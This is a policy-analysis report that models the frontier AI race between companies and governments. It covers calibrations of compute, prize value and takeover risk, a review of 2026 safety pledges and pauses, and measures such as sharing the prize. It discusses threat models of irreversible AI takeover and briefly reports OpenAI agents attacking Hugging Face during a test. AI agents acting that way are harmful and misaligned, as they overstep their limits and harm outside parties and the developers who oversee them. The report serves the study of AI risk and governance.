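The stakes in the race experiment were tiny. At a maximum risk of 60%, the difference between all-safe and none-safe was worth about 64 pence to each player (own arithmetic). Multiplying every payoff by the same amount wouldn't change any of the thresholds, but a company deciding about billions would study its options more carefully than someone earning a bonus in a 20-minute session. Larger stakes don't clearly favour caution, because the prize grows with the possible loss. Like the participants, a company can lose only what it owns, even if the harm to others is far greater.

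Anonymity probably made restraint harder. The players couldn't talk, make promises or build a reputation, and they didn't expect to meet again. Leading AI companies know one another and can make public commitments, and states can negotiate treaties. The communication experiment suggests that such contact would help, though its players were working toward a common target rather than competing for a prize.

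The experiment's main limitation is that a setback hurts only the player it happens to. If a disaster ruined everyone, the compliance threshold for a selfish player would stay the same, but coming second would no longer be safe. People might then be more cautious out of concern for each other, or they might give up on caution because it would no longer protect them. The existing experiments can't show which would happen, because the collective-risk experiments have no race and the race experiment has no shared disaster.

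States may also value second place differently from people competing for £2. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. The participants accepted risks of that size for a small bonus. At their average rate of carelessness, a winner faced a setback risk of about 33% in the 60% condition and 51% in the 90% condition (own arithmetic). But the participants were gambling with money they had just been given, and losing to a stranger did them no lasting harm. Officials would have much more to lose from either a disaster or a defeat, so the experiment can't show which would weigh more heavily with them.

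## Estimating the inputs for the present AI race

The experimenters chose the prize, the income and the risk in their games, but we have to estimate these values for the companies now racing. The evidence ranges from published accounts to guesses.

### Time lost to precautions

Many of the numbers in recent work on pacing come from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals by the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. The group defines a *takeoff period* that starts with the Automated Coder, an AI that fully automates coding, and ends with an AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In its example, three companies developing at full speed get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. The group offers both figures "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about how fast takeoff will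 be and how hard it is to make AI safe. Its members' median dates for the start of the period range from 2027 to 2030.

To work out how much time precautions would take, we need to know how research speed depends on *compute*, the computing power that a company runs. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, assumes that a company at full speed puts 50% of its compute into capability research, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers. Its compute doubles every six months, and halving the share for capability research cuts the speed of research to 71%, not to half. If that share is x percent, the takeoff period in months is

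12 × log₂(1 + 1.83 × √(50/x)).

| Change | Share for capability research | Takeoff period | Speed factor (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 18 months | 1 |
| Safety share rises from 5% to 10% | 45% | 18.6 months | 1.03 |
| Safety share rises from 5% to 25% | 30% | 21 months | 1.17 |
| 70% for customers and 25% for safety | 5% | 33 months | 1.84 |

*Own arithmetic from Gan's formula. In the second and third rows, the extra safety compute comes from capability research.*

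The last row uses minimum shares that the AI Futures Project suggests. The group also assumes that safety research on this scale would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, which shortens the period to 28 months (own arithmetic).

Precautions therefore cause a delay of between zero and about 15 months, which corresponds to a speed factor between 1 and 1.8. Most of the earlier examples use a factor of 1.5, which is in the upper half of that range. The main weakness of these estimates is the assumption about how compute affects research speed. If research slowed in proportion to its compute, all of these delays would be longer.

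Foreign rivals also limit how much time American companies can spend on precautions. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because much Chinese progress comes from copying American models and methods.

Some precautions take almost no time. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding synthetic data to a model's ordinary training to make it better behaved had only a marginal effect on its general capabilities. This is encouraging, but it covers only one method and doesn't show how much a full safety programme would slow a developer down.

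### Cost in compute and money

Anthropic disclosed unusually detailed accounts for its 2026 stock market listing. In 2025, the company had revenue of nearly $4.6 billion and spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure (The Korea Times, *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs*, 2026). In the first half of 2026, it had revenue of $16.29 billion and compute costs of $8.95 billion. Of that compute spending, about $2.4 billion went to serving customers and at least $5.9 billion to training, research and internal use (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026).

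We can combine these accounts with proposals for the share of compute to devote to safety. The AI Futures Project proposes a minimum of 5% at first, rising later to about 25%. Gan recalls that OpenAI pledged in 2023 to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to keeping superintelligence under control.

| | 5% of compute | 25% of compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 8% of revenue | 40% of revenue |
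| First half of 2026 | 3% of revenue | 14% of revenue |

*Cost of a safety share at Anthropic's average compute costs (own arithmetic).*

The burden fell by almost two thirds in a year because revenue grew much faster than spending on compute. In a long race where running income dominates, the collective threshold is the share of income that precautions use up, so on these figures it would be between 0.03 and 0.14 in 2026. In the standard example from Han and colleagues, where c is 1 and b is 4, precautions use up half of the market's income, which now looks far too high.

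These figures cover only one company's compute and assume that a unit of compute is worth what it costs. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic has consistently had more demand than it could serve, so taking compute from customers reduces its sales. If sales fell in proportion to the compute available to customers, taking 5% of the company's total compute from them would cut revenue by about 19%, and taking 25% would leave almost nothing to sell (own arithmetic). Taking the compute from capability research instead would not reduce current revenue but would slow development.

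Gan's paper on compute compares these sources. In his calibration, which uses the AI Futures Project's example, a single company that moves compute from customers to safety research, mostly early in the takeoff period, can cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51% without delaying any new capability. Customers lose 11.5% of the services they would otherwise have received during the period, equivalent to about two months of average service. If the initial probability is 25%, the same reallocation lowers it to 14%.

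In Gan's baseline, it is better to take compute for safety from customers than from capability research, because slowing research would delay the day when research compute becomes available to customers. This changes once capability research takes up more than about 64% of compute, because a company with that much research compute loses less time by giving some up. Gan calculates that Anthropic uses at least 73% of its compute for something other than paying customers. On those figures, some of the compute for safety should come from capability research.

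### The prize against running revenue

Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) puts the company's value at the end of the first day at about $1.3 trillion, or $1.8 trillion counting every right to acquire shares. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) cites media reports of $16.8 billion in third-quarter revenue, or about $67 billion a year. Investors therefore valued Anthropic at 19 to 27 times its annual revenue at that rate (own arithmetic). Unnamed sources cited by The Paypers put OpenAI's annual revenue at $50 billion and its target valuation at $1.25 trillion, which is 25 times revenue.

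If winning is worth $1.3 trillion and a careful race takes three years, the prize is worth $433 billion a year, nearly four times the two companies' combined revenue. With a speed factor of 1.5, the formula from Han and colleagues gives a collective threshold of 0.28 if precautions are free and 0.30 if they take 14% of revenue (own arithmetic). Because the prize is so much larger than revenue, how long precautions take matters much more than how much they cost.

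This could change within a few years. Understanding AI reports that Anthropic needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup what it has committed to spend on compute. If the market's income grew to $433 billion a year, it would equal the yearly value of the prize in this example, and the two thresholds would be 0.20 and 0.26 (own arithmetic).

Share prices are a poor measure of the prize, though. They include the ordinary profits a company can earn without winning the race, and they are already discounted for the chance that it loses. The prize could be close to zero if customers switch easily to whichever model is best, or several times a company's present value if the winner dominates the economy. Prices also change quickly. The Paypers reports that investors' estimates of Anthropic's value fell from as much as $2 trillion in early October to between $1.1 trillion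 and $1.3 trillion in November. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports widespread worry about an AI bubble.

### The disaster probability

The think tank AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ* on the method. In the 2023 survey, 2,778 researchers typically put the chance of future AI advances causing human extinction at 5%, as reported in IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024). Smaller groups that study the danger directly give higher figures. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a second paper by Gan, cites a 25% estimate from the forecasting group Samotsvety for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. It also cites the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who gives 75% for a takeoff with almost no safety effort.

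The models use the chance of disaster if companies skip precautions, whereas the surveys ask what people expect to happen, given whatever precautions they think companies will take. An expert who expects careful development could answer 5% and still believe that a careless race would be very dangerous. Gan makes the same point about the 25% estimate, so he treats it as a conservative low estimate.

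Forecasters give smaller disasters much higher probabilities. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts and skilled forecasters estimated the chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62% and the median forecaster 70%. If the danger were constant, that would be 6% to 7% in any 18 months (own arithmetic). In Han and colleagues' model, a disaster only has to ruin the company responsible. An event of this size could do that, though most of the world would survive it.

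The range for a careless race is therefore roughly 5% to 75%. Both ends are opinions about an event that has never happened, so more polling would not turn them into measurements.

### Why companies race in Gan's calibration

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan models three companies in the AI Futures Project's scenario. Each chooses a fixed share of compute for capability research and always devotes 5% to safety, so even a company that races takes some precautions. A catastrophe caused by any company destroys the value of all three. If they survive, one wins a prize, which Gan assumes is half of the industry's total value.

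Delay has two opposite effects on safety. Companies reach each level of capability with more safety knowledge, and in the model a year of safety research cuts all later danger by 64%. But they also spend longer with dangerous systems in use. The *value of a month* is the net amount by which one more month of delay reduces the *cumulative hazard*, which is the hazard added up over the whole takeoff period. A 75% chance of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.39. At full speed, the value of a month is 8.3%, so an extra month lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.083 and the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 73% (own arithmetic).

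A common rule that maximises the companies' joint value would accept another month of delay whenever it is worth more than 0.25%, the monthly rate at which Gan discounts later profits. A racing company demands much more, for two reasons. It ignores two thirds of the hazard its speed adds, because that part falls on its two rivals, so its minimum rises to 0.75%. It also improves its chance of winning the prize by arriving earlier, which adds 7.5 percentage points. For N companies, each one slows down only until the value of a month falls to

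Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where r is the discount rate, π is the prize's share of the industry's value and κ measures how much a head start helps. Gan's value for κ is 0.075. A company one year ahead of two level rivals then wins 55% of the time, instead of the one third it would win if all were level.

| Situation | Share for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
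| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They compete for the prize, but each counts all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Speed doesn't affect who wins, but each counts a third of the hazard it adds | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

*Gan's results for a full-speed risk of 75%. The 37 months are own arithmetic.*

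The common rule is less close to a halt than it looks, because compute keeps doubling. After 69 months, 0.06% of the company's compute is more than all the compute it had at the start (own arithmetic).

By the companies' own reckoning, their joint value under the rule is about 3.3 times as high as when they race, after allowing for the chance of catastrophe and the delay (this report's calculation). This figure excludes harm to anyone else.

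Neither the prize nor the ignored hazard alone explains racing at 50%, because ignoring most of the hazard also magnifies the effect of the contest. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. Removing it second closes only 39%, and the average is 65%.

However, the contest plays a large role partly because Gan chose κ so that companies would put 50% of their compute into research. He had no independent measurement of how much a head start helps. If κ stays the same but the prize is a quarter of the industry's value instead of half, companies put about 8% into research and the risk falls to 49%.

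### The lower-risk case

When Gan lowers the full-speed risk from 75% to 25%, the common rule reduces that risk to 3.8%. The value of a month at full speed falls from 8.3% to 1.7%, still about seven times the discount rate. The rule allows 0.72% of compute for research, so the takeoff period lasts about 48 months. The companies' joint value is only about 19% higher than when they race (own arithmetic). The contest also matters less, accounting for 69% of the gap when removed first and 44% on average, so the ignored hazard becomes the larger cause.

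In the 75% case, a rule that can delay development by at most a year still leaves a 47% risk. The AI Futures Project puts the risk at around 40% if independent assessors limit the danger each company may create while the United States stays ahead of China. It says such limits could do better than a fixed share of compute because a fixed share adds most of its extra time early, when systems are less capable. Extra time is most useful late in the takeoff, when the danger is greatest and better AI systems can help with safety research.

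### One company, more companies and open research

If one of the three companies adopts the common rule's research share alone, its rivals reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, just over a quarter of the reduction achieved when the rule binds all three. A milder pledge by one company achieves about the same fraction of what it would if all three made it. If one company limits research to 10%, the risk falls to 68%, compared with 52% if all three do.

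The number of companies also has a large effect. Two companies put 11% of their compute into research and face a 53% risk, while four or five put in 95%, the most the model allows, and face an 81% risk. Gan assumes that newcomers bring their own compute and that the total hazard at a given speed is the same for any number of companies. If each newcomer instead adds its own hazard, companies may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in Gan's calculations for up to five companies.

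In this model, completely open research would solve the problem without a rule. If every company published each capability finding immediately, none could get ahead, and each company's research would advance and endanger all of them equally. Each would then choose the same pace as under the common rule. In practice, publication works less well because companies release findings late and keep some private. Published findings would also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

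Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 on safety controls and audits. He concludes that it won't slow the race because it doesn't limit research. It could still make the race less dangerous. If audits led every company to raise its safety share from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%. But the companies would also raise their research share from 50% to 75%, because racing would be safer. With the same safety share and a common rule on research, the risk would be 4%. The model doesn't measure how well audits catch dangerous systems, so the accord may do more good than these figures suggest.

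### Where the calibration fails

Gan can't reproduce a choice by companies to put 50% of their compute into research if the full-speed takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months. A shorter period concentrates the same danger in fewer months, so each month of delay brings more exposure to dangerous systems. Halving the period from 18 months to nine raises the harm from this exposure from 2.6% to 6.4% per month of delay, while the benefit from additional safety knowledge hardly changes. Companies with a nine-month period still race at the maximum of 95% if a head start remains as useful as in the baseline. The failure to reproduce the 50% choice matters because a short takeoff is quite possible. In the AI Futures Project's forecasts, which Gan cites, the medians for this period range from nine to 18 months.

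The calibration also fails when the full-speed risk is below about 12%. The value of a month at 50% research is then less than 0.75%, so companies would go faster than that even without a prize to compete for. Most researchers' estimates, at 5% to 10%, fall in this range. Someone who accepts those estimates as the risk of a careless race can't use Gan's result that the contest is the main cause of racing.

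His results also depend on safety research being productive. At full speed, a month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard by 10.8% through additional knowledge and raises it by 2.6% through longer exposure. If safety research were only a quarter as productive, these effects would nearly cancel, and even under a common rule companies would gain nothing by going slightly slower than 50% (own arithmetic, with the full-speed risk held at 75%). If nothing were learned, companies would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule.

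### Which input reverses the verdict

In the AI Futures Project's example, precautions lower the risk from 75% to 40%, which removes 63% of the cumulative hazard. We follow Gan in assuming that they cause a one-year delay. If precautions remove the same proportion of the hazard at lower levels of risk, we can calculate how much of the race's value the companies could lose to delay and still prefer all-safe.

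| Risk without precautions | Risk with precautions | Largest loss from delay at which all-safe is better |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 40% | 58% |
| 25% | 10% | 17% |
| 10% | 4% | 6% |
| 5% | 2% | 3% |

*Own arithmetic, counting only the companies' payoffs.*

If companies discount later profits at 3% a year, as Gan assumes, the delay reduces the value of the prize by 3%, and all-safe is better at any risk above about 5%. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the risk has to exceed about 15%. If companies divide the prize by the length of the race, as in Han and colleagues' model, extending the race from 18 to 30 months reduces the payoff by 40%, and the risk has to exceed 55% (own arithmetic).

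Gan's model gives similar limits. In that model, the best common rule can't be worse than racing, because it could allow every company 50%. The best rule sets a slower pace than racing when the risk is above about 4% if companies discount at 3% a year, or above about 13% if they discount at 10% (own arithmetic).

The disaster probability is therefore the input most likely to change whether all-safe is better. At 75%, all-safe is better under all three ways of valuing time. At 25%, it is better unless the prize is divided by the length of the race. At 5% to 10%, where the survey estimates lie, the answer depends on whether companies' annual discount rate is closer to 3% or 10%.

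The conclusion can also reverse depending on how effective the precautions are. At a risk of 25% and a discount rate of 10%, precautions must remove more than about a third of the cumulative hazard to be worth a year's delay (own arithmetic). Rules that take a year but mainly produce paperwork would not meet that threshold.

The financial cost matters much less. Spending 14% of Anthropic's revenue on safety compute for a year would take about $9 billion, less than 1% of the company's market value (own arithmetic). That would change whether universal precautions are optimal only when the case is already close. The size of the prize matters mainly because it determines how much value a delay would lose.

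All these limits count only the companies' payoffs. If a disaster also costs everyone else ten times what the companies stand to earn, then even at a 5% risk, all-safe is better for society unless the delay costs the companies more than about 35% of the race's value (own arithmetic). From the public's standpoint, even the low survey estimates support precautions at either discount rate.

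## Judging whether rivals will comply

In a stag hunt, a company can judge whether to trust its rivals only by what they promise and what they do. Promises alone are weak evidence. A company in a prisoner's dilemma also gains when its rivals slow down, so it too has good reason to promise that it will slow down with them. Once one company has visibly slowed down, its rivals do the same in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma they use the chance to get ahead.

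### What to look for in a pledge

A company in a stag hunt would want to pledge precautions on the condition that its rivals take similar ones, rather than unconditionally. But the value of a conditional pledge depends on the evidence that rivals have met the condition, because a company that can't tell whether they are being careful never has to act.

Outsiders also have to be able to check whether the company is keeping its promises. Even a sincere promise to limit how quickly AI helps build its own successor could reassure nobody, because the work happens inside the company, where outsiders can't see it.

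How much a company would lose by keeping a pledge that others ignored also matters. Publishing a policy or admitting auditors barely slows a company down, so it might do either in both games. Delaying a model by months could make it lose the lead, so a company that does this without an accident of its own to deal with gives much better evidence that it values restraint.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

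According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. The commitment looked unconditional, but *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post defending the later changes, points out that Anthropic had always warned that it might withdraw key commitments if other developers didn't adhere to similar ones.

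In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause dangerous AI development. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it declines to follow the industry-wide recommendations alone. Anthropic cites a collective action problem, in which "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" if one developer paused while others carried on, although it added that this situation had not yet arisen. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, telling Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the company abandoned a commitment not to go ahead when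 doing so would be dangerous.

The withdrawal fits both games, because even a company that would happily pause alongside its rivals withdraws if it doesn't trust them to pause too. An appendix on competitors is more informative.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
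| Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their safety, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that costs no more to adopt | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| The race is close and at least one competitor is careless | No commitment to delay |

*Commitments in the appendix. The last row is the case that the other three leave out.*

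The second row almost defines how to play a stag hunt. Its condition is hard to meet because Anthropic needs strong evidence about every relevant competitor. With four competitors, Anthropic would have to be about 97% sure that each will comply to be 90% sure that they all will (this report's arithmetic, treating them as independent). Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

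The commitments in the first two rows also apply only to "highly capable" models, which in February meant models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* narrows this definition by excluding cases where overall progress is steady or slowing, even if Anthropic thinks progress is dramatically faster than it would be without AI tools. The same version adds that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in situations the table doesn't cover, but a rival can't rely on this because the decision is entirely Anthropic's.

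Under the policy, if Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by arguing that other developers create the same risks anyway, it must publish a comparison with its competitors. If that argument plays a major role, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the decision. Observers could tell from such a comparison in one of the company's regular risk reports that it had stopped waiting for others to be careful.

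### Clauses that loosen safeguards

GovAI counts 11 other companies that have adopted similar frameworks, so rivals did follow Anthropic in publishing a policy. Some of these policies also depend on what competitors do. In its February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind warned that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed the company to lower its own requirements if a rival released a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened, judge that lowering its requirements wouldn't meaningfully add to the overall risk, and announce the change. Its safeguards would also have to stay stronger than the rival's.

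This clause and Anthropic's appendix have opposite defaults when nobody knows what rivals are doing. OpenAI's safeguards stay in place until somebody shows that a rival has been careless, whereas Anthropic's commitment to match its competitors' safety begins only when somebody shows that all of them have been careful. Developers in this race are usually uncertain about their rivals, so OpenAI's commitment is stronger, at least on paper.

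If every company followed a clause like OpenAI's, none could start a decline in safety, because each could loosen its safeguards only after another had released a dangerous system. But a single company without such a clause could start one. The clause also doesn't limit speed, so a company can race as fast as it likes while keeping all its safeguards.

### The letter and the essay

The letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the tools as a way to slow development if that ever becomes necessary. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed the letter, according to the think tank IFP. The signatories say every company and country faces intense pressure "not to unilaterally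 slow", and they don't promise to slow down themselves.

John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed the letter because it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Common knowledge means that everybody knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. Common knowledge can help in a stag hunt but not in a prisoner's dilemma, so Schulman's comment suggests that he sees the race as a stag hunt. The letter itself doesn't suggest that the race is one, since companies in a prisoner's dilemma would want tools for enforcing a common limit even more. Although OpenAI's chief scientist and an Anthropic co-founder signed it, most signatories don't decide how fast their companies go.

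In September 2026, Amodei proposed three steps with different conditions in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic committed immediately to giving outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, whatever its rivals did. Limits on the pace of AI progress would need coordination among companies in democratic countries, and the third step would need coordination with authoritarian governments. The unconditional step is also the least burdensome. Evaluators take up some of a company's staff time and reduce its secrecy, but they don't slow its research, while the steps that would slow it all depend on coordination with others.

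The evaluators could still matter, because Amodei presents them as the key to verifying any later limit. A company that wanted to be trusted would be the first to invite them in, while one that planned to cheat would not want them inside.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators with the same access on the day the essay appeared. The next day he wrote that companies needn't wait for legislation or an exemption from antitrust law, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* Elon Musk replied "Dario is right" but named no measure his own company would take. International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* notes that Anthropic is a major customer for his data centres. Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said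 the essay pointed "towards the right path forward" but that details still had to be worked out. He linked it to his company's own proposal for an industry standards body.

So within two days one rival had matched the least demanding step, and the others quoted here had expressed support. That is less reciprocity than the headlines suggested. OpenAI's quick response may also have had little to do with trust. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then almost always become more interested in those practices. Competition for staff can spread undemanding precautions in any type of game, because it rewards each company for adopting them whether or not its rivals do.

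Antitrust law makes it harder to tell why the companies have not agreed on speed. Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. By November, lawyers were advising laboratories on how to reduce the antitrust risk of safety agreements (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026, *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*). Two companies that both wanted to slow down might avoid discussing it because of this risk. Altman's reply weakens that excuse for not discussing shared safety standards, though not necessarily for not discussing a joint limit on output.

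### What became of the promises

Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, according to Amodei's second essay. In September he promised them desks, badges, company laptops and permissions mostly comparable to those of the company's own risk assessment teams. In December, thezvi wrote in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the laboratories were letting evaluators in but not giving them the full access they had promised, because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to protect. This is one commentator's account, but access is the right thing to check, because an evaluator who sees finished models but not the research behind them can't tell whether a company is keeping to a speed limit.

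Amodei says that the White House accord advocated steps similar to embedded evaluation across the industry. Since the accord doesn't limit research, it is easy to keep, and compliance with it wouldn't show whether companies would keep a promise that meant losing the lead.

### Pauses and delays in 2026

| Company | What it held back | Length | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Training of its most capable model, GPT-6 Astra | A little over two weeks | Its own agents had behaved in unintended ways |
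| Anthropic | Initial training of its next frontier model | At least six weeks, from November to January | To improve security and alignment |
| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Until it is better at flagging misuse | Gaps in its own safeguards |
| Anthropic | Use of each newly trained frontier model in research on its successors | 14 days | To give people time to study it first |

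OpenAI's pause in the summer came after a swarm of its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. A company that has just lost control of its agents has reason to pause regardless of what its rivals do. The pause shows that OpenAI will give up some time when its own systems pose an obvious danger, but not how it would respond if a rival slowed down.

Anthropic's hold on releases, described in Freedom Bunker's hostile commentary *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), also concerns the company's own safeguards. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* quotes Amodei as saying that the six-week training delay, by contrast, was not caused by a security incident or any credible concern that one had occurred. La Nación also reports that the company moved more than 100 employees from its main capabilities teams to alignment and security.

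This makes the delay the best evidence in the record that a leading company will slow down without being forced to. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead, and between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China. Under Gan's assumption about the value of a head start, a company level with two rivals would lower its chance of winning from 33% to about 31% by falling six weeks behind them. If the prize is $1.3 trillion, that drop costs the company nearly $30 billion on average (own arithmetic). The real loss could be smaller if the company uses the time to improve its existing models.

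Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on news of the delay. Shareholders didn't appear to punish the company for a delay of this length, but one morning's trading is poor evidence, especially since the announcement also included proposals for a law that might restrain competitors.

The 14-day wait is shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require of everyone. The difference, at least 46 days, shows roughly how much longer Anthropic would wait if its rivals had to wait too. But part of the difference may exist because the 14-day wait is experimental.

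### Whether rivals slowed down too

The same hostile commentary reports that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, and that Google says the last of them ranks first on an index of coding agents. These releases can't have been an attempt to take advantage of Anthropic's delay, because Amodei didn't announce it until 30 November. Hassabis's support in September didn't stop Google from releasing models quickly, but this didn't break a promise. He hadn't promised to slow down, and pacing in Amodei's sense allows new releases as long as safety work keeps up.

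Rivals can reciprocate a delay in training only if they know about it, and outsiders can't see a delay, or a secret acceleration, until the company announces it. OpenAI and Google therefore couldn't have responded to this delay before it was announced in December, and there is no evidence yet of how they responded.

Anthropic also gave its rivals little reason to match its delay. It says it will extend the delay beyond January if it isn't satisfied with its own progress on security and alignment, but it doesn't tie an extension to what its rivals do. A company trying to move a stag hunt from racing to restraint could have offered to wait another six weeks for every competitor that also waited.

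Sceptics explain the whole campaign as self-interest. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive called for everybody to slow down. A leader gains from a limit that keeps competitors in their current order, and in some of the models described earlier, a leader slows down on its own when its lead is large enough. Self-interest explains the proposed law better than the delay, because Anthropic led by only months and a delay that binds nobody else lets rivals catch up.

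### The United States and China

Governments have moved less than companies. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown with the words "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's development and preserve an American monopoly. The newspaper had some grounds for suspicion, because Amodei had combined his call for coordination with support for limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, as The Indian Express reports in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

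Later in September the two governments agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. Amodei applauds both steps in his second essay. A hotline can prevent a misunderstanding after an accident, but it doesn't limit what either side builds, so there is not yet an agreement on pace for either side to comply with. IFP recommends using the two countries' AI dialogue to write joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify compliance. Until those exist, two governments that both preferred restraint would still have no way to assure each other of it.

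### Stag hunt or prisoner's dilemma

In their public statements, the two governments sound as if they are in a prisoner's dilemma. A leader who believes that the winner takes everything, and who doesn't mention the chance of losing control, would build even if the other side held back. Such statements are partly bargaining, and a serious accident could change the belief behind them, but there is no sign yet that either government is only waiting for assurance that the other will hold back.

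The case for calling the race between companies a stag hunt begins with Anthropic's change of position during 2026. In February it gave up its pledge to pause because rivals might not follow. By November it had delayed a model even though no rival had promised to do the same. Greater trust in rivals is unlikely to explain the change. Amodei's explanation is that AI had begun to speed up its own development and the Hugging Face attack had shown what badly behaved agents could do. In every model that sorts races by the probability of disaster, a higher probability turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. If other companies have drawn the same conclusion from the same events, more of them may now be willing to slow down together.

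However, rivals have so far matched only steps that required little sacrifice, and companies have reportedly given evaluators less access than they promised. OpenAI's two-week pause followed its own accident. No company has yet delayed a model because a competitor delayed one first, as companies would in a stag hunt but not in a prisoner's dilemma.

The answer also depends on which precaution we mean. Amodei calls a complete pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build AI first, AI's benefits are great, and he believes that companies can build it safely. A universal pause would remove only the first reason. thezvi asks him whether he would want an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties. If he would not, a pause is not a stag hunt for Anthropic, because the company would prefer that everybody kept building, and even full assurance that rivals would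 comply would not change its choice.

On slowing the pace of development, the evidence weakly favors a stag hunt in which the companies have not yet tested one another. That evidence is mainly one company's six-week delay. If OpenAI or Google now postponed a major training run without having had an accident itself, that would be much stronger evidence of a stag hunt than all the statements made in September. If both sped up while Anthropic waited, the prisoner's dilemma would be the better description, and reassurance would not be enough to slow them down.

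## Measures that make universal precautions best for each developer

Reassurance can't solve a prisoner's dilemma, so a measure has to change what the developers earn. In the 100-round race with a prize of 10,000 and a speed factor of 1.5, two careful developers each average 50 per round from the prize. At a disaster probability of 0.6, a careless developer racing a careful one averages 60. Any measure that closes this gap of 10 makes all-safe stable in this race. The examples below leave out running income except where they concern long races.

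### Sharing the prize

A developer gains less by cheating if it has to give part of the prize to the loser. If the loser's share is z, the compliance threshold in a short race falls from 1 − 1/(2s) to

1 − 1/(2s(1 − z)).

| Loser's share (z) | Compliance threshold | Risk-dominance threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

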